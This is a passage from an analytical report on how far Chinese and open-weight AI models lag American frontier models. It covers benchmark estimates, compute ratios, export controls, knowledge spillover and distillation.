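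Including Mythos Preview would increase the gap in points and the forward-looking lag. It would not change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because Kimi K3 is far below both Mythos Preview and the public models that came close to it.

Unequal testing conditions also exaggerate the measured gap between closed and open models. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party companies that promise not to keep the data, and some of these companies serve slightly faulty versions. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open models and thinks it probably underestimated them a little. OpenAI has had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, which may have raised its scores there. Evaluators also tend to test more closed models than open ones. Because the threshold method records the first model to cross each threshold, this gives closed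 models more chances to cross early by luck.

In April 2026 the best open-weight models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, scoring 54 against its 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In mid-June GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind Claude Fable 5, and by late November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the best closed one. These gaps can't be compared directly, because Artificial Analysis revised the index in between and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Raschka avoids this problem by using one early version of the index throughout. His estimate of DeepSeek R1's lag, 130 days, agrees with the 4.3 months in the LessWrong post, which used other benchmarks, because both match R1 to OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024.

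### The readings from October to December 2026

Four estimates from the autumn of 2026 cover much the same field.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best Chinese and American models on LiveBench | 3% |
| 16 October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| 27 November | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models in general | "up to nine months" |
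| 3 December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

The highest figure, nine months, has the least support. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* names no source for it and presents it as a projection. The article expects tighter American rules on renting chips abroad, and new defences against training on American models' outputs, to slow Chinese developers. It also reports an Epoch finding as a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but Epoch's own listing gives that gap for cybersecurity alone. It credits Mozilla with an estimate of three to six months from September, while Mozilla's announcement of its report gives the gap as 3%.

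A better-documented estimate covers an earlier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, assessed it in spring 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American systems overall, according to the business news site Inc. Russia. That is at the low end of the eight to ten months that *How far behind are open models* found on private tests.

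Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro concern the same pair of models. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model and grew by a day each day until the next open model came out. Figures taken at release are therefore always lower than averages over time, such as Epoch's four months. Most of the open models he tracks were two to six months behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

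On Raschka's fixed index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 in early December, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had since released. Tom's Hardware gives the same two models 47 and 65 on the revised Artificial Analysis index, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. The revised index includes a test of how often a model invents facts. On the older one, Moonshot, Kimi's developer, was about two months behind Anthropic at release. Both results can be accurate if Chinese developers do well on the kinds of task that have been in public benchmarks for years and worse on newly added ones. In that case, their lag on work that no benchmark yet covers would be longer than Raschka's figure.

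## Compute and better algorithms as sources of a lasting lead

A developer can be ahead because it has more computing power than its rivals or because its algorithms get more out of each operation. Effective compute is the product of the two, so a tenfold advantage in either counts the same when a model is released. Afterward, a rival that learns the leader's new algorithm can run it on chips it already has, but to match the leader's computing power it has to get more chips.

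### Why chips are harder to copy than ideas

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if recent growth continues, the largest AI system of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Few companies could pay for that. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

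According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, a Chinese company with enough money would still struggle to get the chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have kept them out of China since 2019. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory. American rules have barred it from China since December 2024, and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough of it. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, put Chinese-made memory into only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips and used stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes for the rest.

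Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of AI computing power to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it gets no foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would reach only about 11% even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplies. Chinese chips also have less reliable software, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes a delay in training DeepSeek's next model to its use of Huawei chips. China has plenty of electricity, as Aschenbrenner pointed out in 2024, so chips limit it more than power does.

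An algorithm is much easier to move than compute because it fits in a paper or a researcher's memory. Competitors may also find it independently. A company can keep an algorithm secret for a time, but little of its lead remains once the secret is out. Epoch AI points out that even a rival that understood a new model's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

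Some algorithms give developers with more compute a bigger advantage, even after everyone knows them. The efficiency gain from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, grows with the compute used for training, so a company with ten times the chips gains more from the same published idea. Testing whether an idea still works at large scale also takes chips, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Part of any algorithmic lead therefore comes from having had more compute a year or two earlier.

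### Converting a compute advantage into months

Suppose that the leader has *R* times as much computing power as the follower, that both use equally good algorithms, and that each side's effective compute grows by a factor of *G* every year. After *t* years the follower has *G*^*t* times what it has today. It reaches the leader's present level when

*G*^*t* = *R*

Solving for *t* and converting years to months gives

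lag in months = 12 × ln(*R*) / ln(*G*)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The factor *G* is the yearly growth in computing power multiplied by the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If algorithms also become three to four times as efficient each year, effective compute grows roughly 12- to 16-fold a year. With *R* = 10 and *G* = 15, the lag is 12 × 2.30 / 2.71, or about 10 months. This lag and the others below that come from the formula are calculations.

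The formula doesn't depend on the date, so a constant compute ratio gives a constant lag. A leader with ten times its follower's compute is ten months ahead this year and, if the ratio is the same in five years, will be ten months ahead then too. To pull further away, it has to raise the ratio. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio, each doubling adds only about three months, and a hundredfold advantage gives a lead of about 20 months.

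Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, would require the US to have 15 to 225 times as much compute as China. The elevenfold advantage that Anthropic expects from stricter controls would give a lead of less than 11 months. The scenario therefore depends on more than chips, and Anthropic also cites AI systems that speed up research.

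If *G* is lower, any given ratio amounts to a longer lead. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, a tenfold advantage would be a lead of 17 months instead of 10. Growth could slow that much, since training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Chinese developers with a fraction of the compute

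The ratio of American to Chinese compute depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Other estimates count chips by location or by manufacturer.

| What the estimate compares | Source | Ratio | Lag if *G* = 15 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of large AI supercomputers, 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 5 | 7 |
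| Chips that have ended up in each country since 2022 | Epoch AI | 7 | 9 |
| Chips owned by five American companies and by all Chinese ones, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | about 14 | 12 |
| Total AI computing power, 2026 | 80,000 Hours | about 16 | 12 |
| Production of AI computing power | 80,000 Hours | about 50 | 17 |

Nobody knows the most relevant ratio, which would compare the computing power that each side's developers can actually use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The upper figure is nearly half of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, so it is a limit and hardly a realistic estimate.

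80,000 Hours reports that researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, which is close to the formula's result for a ratio of 16. But the best Chinese models match American ones from about six and a half months earlier, a lag the formula gives for a ratio of only about four.

DeepSeek's R1 also lagged by less than the difference in compute would predict. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. A tenfold difference should mean a ten-month lag, but R1 came out about four months after o1-preview, the model it matched.

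One reason may be that the American figure includes many chips that do not train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 5 million. American developers also serve far more customers. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as the chatbot of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has monthly users, and answering their questions takes chips away from research. The ratio for training could therefore be well below 16.

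The assumption of equally good algorithms may also fail because a follower can copy the leader. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies can close about half the gap by training on American models' outputs, as much as they would with four times as many chips.

A third possibility is that the estimate of *G* is too low for a follower. Catching up depends on how fast the compute needed to reach an *existing* level of capability falls, which may be faster than progress at the frontier. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on LessWrong, suggests a rate far above the usual estimate of threefold. With 60 in place of three to four, *G* is about 250 and a 16-fold ratio gives a lag of six months, almost exactly the one observed. A commenter thought 60 was too high but three too low. This explanation overlaps with the previous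 one because part of the fast decline in required compute comes from copying, so the two effects should not be added together.

The formula explains how the gap has changed over time better than it explains the gap's size. It predicts that a constant compute ratio produces a constant lag. Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap has not changed much.

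### xAI and Meta

If compute alone determined which project led, the owner of the largest data centre would have the best model. In September 2024 xAI, now called SpaceXAI, owned the largest. According to Epoch AI, its Colossus 1 site then had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips, and twice that by February 2025. A site that Amazon runs for Anthropic overtook it in June 2025.

xAI used its chips freely. At equal efficiency, Grok 4's sevenfold advantage over GPT-5 in training compute should have been worth a lead of eight to nine months, but GPT-5 passed it within a month. Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 inefficient for their size. OpenAI's methods were evidently good enough to make up for the difference in that one training run.

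The hardware lead did not last either. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a company with a site twice the size of any rival's can expect to be matched in about seven months. xAI holds the record again with Colossus 2, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. A company with spare chips and a weaker model can earn money by renting the chips to a competitor, but this reduces its advantage.

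Meta is a less clear case. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) places it among the five AI developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Meta's Prometheus has also held the record for largest data centre. Yet in April 2025 Llama 4 Maverick trailed by more than eleven points, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace. It is hard to say how far Meta's chips could have prevented this, because the company also runs huge services of its own, and Epoch is not sure that its AI lab gets even half of its computing power.

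Compute still matters despite these failures. Every company that has held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 belongs to that group of five. Within the group, though, more compute has not reliably meant a better model. Anthropic, which took first place in June 2026, had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

### Whether a poorer developer can out-invent a richer one

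Epoch AI's April 2026 essay, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, asks whether better techniques can make up for having less compute. It notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. A new technique narrows such a gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

Epoch AI finds little reason to expect poorer developers to invent faster than richer ones, which can afford more experiments and outbid them for researchers. It notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have abundant compute, developed large Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training, and reasoning models, though it concedes that these ideas may not have needed much compute to discover.

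However, Epoch argues that a shortage of chips pushes developers towards risky ideas that save compute, while a company whose training runs are many times larger loses many times more when a risky idea fails, and so tends to stay with methods that work. DeepSeek's inventions include a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running and a method of training by trial and error that uses less compute. Moonshot attributes the performance of Kimi K3 to changes in the model's architecture, and Z.ai claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large.

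SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* makes a stronger claim for followers. It describes a cycle in which a frontier company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, the others work out how it did so, and the gap closes until the next jump. It finds that open models have caught up in half the time in each successive era, measured from the era's first closed model. Epoch's index does not clearly show this pattern, since the average lag of open models did not shrink between the two periods that Epoch measured. Both results may hold, because SemiAnalysis measures from the start of each era and Epoch averages over every day, including the days after a new jump.

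Epoch concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot fully make up for the shortfall. Copying the leaders' methods does not help enough, since the richer companies also learn from their rivals. Training on the outputs of the leaders' models shrinks the gap several-fold but does not close it. Epoch does not rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models, and it describes its evidence as limited. Its conclusion fits the record so far, as Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier but have never led it.

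### Export controls and rented chips

The verdict applies to Chinese companies only while they are short of chips, and governments have a good deal of control over that shortage. The United States has tightened its export controls on advanced chips, unevenly, since October 2022, but in January 2026 it approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. To protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

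Chinese companies also found ways around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fell just under the legal limits. Renting was the biggest channel. In 2025, for example, four engineers who had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia flew there from Beijing with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished model.

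Renting was possible because the controls covered shipments of chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that a company selling computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. But in November 2026 the bureau announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

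Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Since 19 November, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power has needed a licence, wherever the data centre is. Linked sites count together towards the limit, and the rule can cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such customers. Operators that were already providing the service have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

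The limit equals about 750 H100s. Running at 30% of their peak speed, those chips would need about seven months to supply the training compute that Epoch estimates for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from 2025, with no capacity left for experiments. Chinese companies can still rent enough compute under the limit for small models, but not enough to train flagship models as quickly as they have been.

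Early reports suggest that the rule is having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that Z.ai may not release its next flagship until early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which prefers to rent abroad, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The story's sources attribute the delays at both companies partly to American developers' defences against copying.

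By the formula, a developer that lost about three-quarters of its compute and kept the same algorithms would fall another six months behind. A loss that large is plausible for a company that does most of its training on rented foreign chips. The effect should be smaller for China as a whole, because Alibaba, ByteDance and others own chips at home. Losing half of all Chinese compute would add only about three months. The lag would keep growing only if Chinese compute kept falling further behind. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less certain about the longer run because China may by then make far more of its own chips.

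## How knowledge spreads through staff, publications and shared suppliers

A developer that cannot buy as many chips as its rival can still learn from that rival. *Spillover* is knowledge gained by one developer that others obtain without doing all the work themselves. Sometimes competitors learn only that a method works, which helps them decide where to put their own researchers and chips. At other times they learn how it works, including the steps, settings and data needed to reproduce it. With reasoning models, competitors learned these two things four months apart.

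### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, and released an early version, o1-preview. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that the company had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Any competitor could now see that the approach worked and that more computing power would improve it.

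OpenAI withheld the details of o1's training algorithm and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning.

About four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and published its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) first describes a trial version called R1-Zero, which learned without any human-written examples of reasoning. It earned rewards that simple rules could decide, for instance when its answer matched the known one or its code ran correctly. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*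 (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, also describes:

1. The model studied thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It practised reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and consistent use of one language.
3. It produced many answers, and DeepSeek trained it on the best of them mixed with other material, about 800,000 examples in all.
4. It practised on all kinds of tasks, with a second neural network judging its answers for qualities such as helpfulness.

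Four months is very fast. If DeepSeek had started only after OpenAI's announcement, it would have had about a month to work out the method, given the three months Epoch AI allows for training. It had probably been working on something similar already, and o1's results would have shown it that the approach deserved more chips.

R1 caused alarm in the United States. On 27 January 2025, a week after its release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips than expected. Qian argues that many people are still in this "DeepSeek shock" and suspect that China has a secret advantage that benchmarks do not capture. Later results give this suspicion little support, since no Chinese model passed OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, until January 2026. R1 was good evidence that a follower could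 reproduce a known result quickly, but weak evidence about what it costs to get such a result first.

Other companies progressed at very different speeds. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, took first place on Epoch's index six and a half months after o1-preview. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was still far behind the frontier when it was released, even though Meta had plenty of chips and DeepSeek had published its method more than two months earlier. Meta then tried to hire people who had already built reasoning models.

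### What staff take with them

Published methods leave things out. Facebook's Go researchers had to find several of AlphaGo Zero's settings by experiment, but someone who had worked on the original system would already know them. That person would also know which ideas had failed, and companies rarely publish that information.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data (Fortune, 2026). Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took charge of Meta's AI work. In a memo to staff, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 leading researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chief research officer compared the hiring to a burglary.

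Four of the OpenAI researchers signed with Meta on 27 June, according to Gurman and Wagner (2025). One was Hongyu Ren, whom OpenAI had introduced as a key contributor to o1 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk it posted the previous October. DeepSeek had published its recipe five months before he moved. Meta could have used that recipe for free, so its offers suggest that it valued experience the paper did not contain. Meta may also have been paying for talent in general, or to weaken a competitor.

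Meta released Muse Spark, its first model from the new group, in April 2026. Wang said his team had rebuilt everything, including the data pipelines, from scratch in nine months (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that the company can now reach Llama 4 Maverick's ability with less than a tenth of the training compute. The two models came out a year apart, and the usual estimate is that algorithms become three to four times as efficient each year. Meta's gain was therefore about three times that of an ordinary year, as one would expect from a company learning methods that others already had.

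The evidence has weaknesses. The improvement is Meta's own estimate, extrapolated from small models. Meta was also spending heavily on data centres and data, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the new staff. Meta said Muse Spark was still behind in coding and in long tasks for agents. New staff also know only what their old employer knew when they left. Meta needed nine months to turn that knowledge into a product, and its rivals kept improving in the meantime.

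Researchers also leave to start their own companies. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 independent research laboratories founded within two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. David Silver, one of the main researchers behind AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for one start-up, and in August 2026 four senior Google researchers founded another, Discovery Loop (Kumar, 2026, *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*). An investor in a third start-up, quoted in in.gr's *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026), a Greek report based on the broadcaster CNBC, said founders from leading laboratories have a "unique" view of what works at scale and what the big companies neglect. She has money at stake, but her description fits the motive other investors gave, that commercial pressure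 leaves researchers at large companies little freedom to explore.

Few of these start-ups compete closely with the companies their founders left. Fewer than 35% of the 29 sell a product, and many are pursuing ideas that the large developers passed over. The main exception is Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and has since overtaken OpenAI on Epoch's index.

Some founders later join large AI companies, including their former employers. OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab with about 20 of her former colleagues. Meta hired one of its co-founders in 2025, and in January 2026 OpenAI hired another, along with the start-up's chief technology officer. Meta also hired a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. According to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent*, Meta had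 tried to buy both start-ups before hiring from them. Such hiring can give a large company access to what its former staff have learned elsewhere, or to what a competitor's former staff know.

### Researchers between the United States and China

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tests the common worry that Chinese researchers will train in the United States and take their skills home. It uses a 2020 study's list of the 675 people who wrote 175 randomly chosen papers from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and worked or studied at an American institution. In 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

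Of the ten who returned to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. Counting returnees does not measure what each of them knows, and a single returnee now runs one of the strongest Chinese developers.

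The sample also misses researchers who did not publish at NeurIPS in 2019, including younger people who have since learned to build reasoning models at American companies. No comparable figures exist for them. Qian thinks researchers still move mainly from China to the United States, because American companies have more computing power and Chinese ones pay about an eighth as much.

Fewer Chinese researchers may be moving to the United States. Among authors at the NeurIPS conference, the share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang see this as a threat to American strength. Its effect on the spread of knowledge is mixed, since China trains more experts of its own but fewer people have worked in both countries.

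### What companies publish

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017 in enough detail for anyone to build one. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and after the success of ChatGPT, Google's investors worried that the company had given away its lead. OpenAI in turn became secretive. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method.

Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules too, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 after interviewing seven current and former scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the main points. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before release, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Former staff said the company was especially reluctant to publish methods that competitors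 could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said.

If a competitor learned about a method only from the paper, after the six-month wait, and then needed three months to train a model with it, the competitor would be about nine months behind. Followers have usually been closer than that, so they must be learning much of what they need before the papers come out, or finding it themselves.

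Chinese developers publish much more. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Chan (2026) says that many of them release model weights together with detailed technical reports. Other developers use this work. For example, DeepSeek developed a form of the Transformer's attention mechanism that needs less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Chan argues that publishing has helped Chinese companies win users around the world, especially developers who care about cost. They may stop publishing if that benefit disappears. Meta published its Llama models but kept its later Muse Spark model closed.

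### Suppliers that serve everyone

Leading American developers often buy from the same companies, and sometimes from each other. Goldman notes that OpenAI reportedly began using Google's AI chips in 2025, although the two companies' models compete. When a supplier designs a better chip, every customer that can buy it gets more computing power for its money without doing the design work.

Chinese companies have less access to these suppliers than they once did. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, according to Chan, Chinese chips had taken nearly 41% of it. The Chinese chips are slower, so buyers who switch lose part of the benefit of Nvidia's engineering.

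Data suppliers may do more to spread a particular company's methods. A language model's early training mostly uses text from the web, which is much the same for every developer, but later training uses specialised material that developers often buy. One example is a training environment, a simulated workplace such as a software project with automatic tests, where a model practises a task and receives a score. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that this later training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

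According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and environments, and sellers often offer the same products more widely and far more cheaply months later. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example, a company that waits a few months pays a tenth of what an identical rival paid, gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else. ChinaTalk gives no actual prices, so the size of the saving is unknown. The buyer is also behind for as long as it waits, so buying late can help a poorer company stay within a few months of the leaders but cannot put it ahead.

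### Limits on what followers gain

Leading companies also learn from those behind them. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as Z.ai can, and ChinaTalk points out that Chinese inventions reach them, though American inventions far outnumber Chinese ones. Publications and staff may now benefit the United States more than China, since Chinese companies publish more of their methods and most of the researchers in the Carnegie sample stayed in America. Chinese companies probably gain mainly from seeing which methods work, from cheaper data and from the outputs of American models.

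It is hard to say how many months Chinese companies gain from all this. ChinaTalk suspects the total is somewhat more than the six and a half months that the Institute for Progress credits to training on American models' outputs, because data, staff and stolen secrets also help. The 13-month lag estimated from computing power alone assumes that Chinese algorithms are as good as American ones, which is roughly true in large part because knowledge spreads through staff and papers. If Chinese companies had to find every idea themselves, they would probably be more than 13 months behind.

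Growing secrecy should slow the spread of knowledge through some of these channels. A company that sells a new model at least reveals to competitors that the model's abilities are possible, but it can use the model privately first. ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate of the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

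A method stops being secret as soon as one developer that knows it publishes it. OpenAI kept o1's training private, but four months later DeepSeek published a working recipe that any developer with enough chips and experience could use. A leader's secrets therefore last longer if its followers also have reasons to keep their methods private. Alibaba has published many of its models but already keeps some of its best ones closed.

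## Training on a rival's model outputs

A company that sells access to a closed model can hide its methods and parameters from customers, but not the model's answers. A competitor can collect those answers and train its own model on them, a practice called *distillation*. American developers and officials think distillation largely explains why Chinese models have stayed so close to American ones. Chinese companies and researchers dispute this, and some independent analysts doubt that the effect is so large.

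### How one model learns from another

Researchers call the stronger model the *teacher* and the weaker one the *student*. The student's developer works in four steps:

1. It writes a large number of questions or tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out bad answers, such as wrong solutions or code that fails its tests.
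4. It trains the student to predict the answers that remain, much as language models learn from text on the web.

A student model can also learn from the teacher model's judgements about which answers are better and why, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says, but they object when a competitor distils their models without permission.

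"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, cited the 2015 paper on the technique, in which Google researchers trained a small network to match the probabilities that a larger one gave to every possible answer. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, which contains less information than those probabilities. Epoch AI calls the newer use of the word inaccurate.

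Distillation saves money because a model that learns by trial and error may fail at a problem many times before it succeeds, and the developer pays for every attempt. A transcript from the teacher model gives the student model a successful attempt straight away.

Mathematics and code transfer best because a computer can easily check whether a solution is correct or a program passes its tests, which lets the developer filter millions of examples automatically. Developers can't filter legal advice or historical analysis this way, so the student model also learns the teacher model's mistakes.

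Distillation cannot replace all of the student's own practice. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, describes copied data as mostly a "cold start". A model that fails every attempt earns no rewards, so it learns nothing from practice until a teacher's examples help it to succeed sometimes. The big gains then come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the student's developer needs its own chips and training environments for that.

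The Zyphra researcher also thinks Chinese experts could write training data as good as what American companies buy. In his view, Chinese companies distil because it is much cheaper and less trouble than hiring people.

### What smaller models kept from R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models built on versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each word it writes, and the table gives the smaller figure. Epoch AI collected the scores.

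| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is an exam for very strong American high-school students, and MATH is a set of easier competition problems. GPQA tests graduate-level science with four choices per question, so guessing yields a score of about 25%.

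From the 32-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion one, the MATH score falls by less than two points, while GPQA falls by 13 and AIME by 17. The smallest model still solves most of the MATH problems but is only about nine points better than guessing on GPQA. A small model can learn a method for solving familiar kinds of problems, but it has much less room for the facts needed to answer science questions. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

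The table has no scores for the student models before distillation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that one small model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a tiny amount compared with the text used in a large model's early training.

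Epoch AI tried to turn such results into savings of computing power. On GPQA, the distilled models did as well as ordinary models with several times more compute in early training. On MATH, the saving was a hundredfold or more. Epoch distrusts a method whose result depends so much on the test, so it also looked for examples with a wider range of tests:

- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
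- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

Epoch concluded that distillation may cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but called the evidence patchy. The Olmo result concerns training data and the evidence from mini models concerns model size, and nobody knows exactly how either converts into compute.

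### The accusations

OpenAI suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

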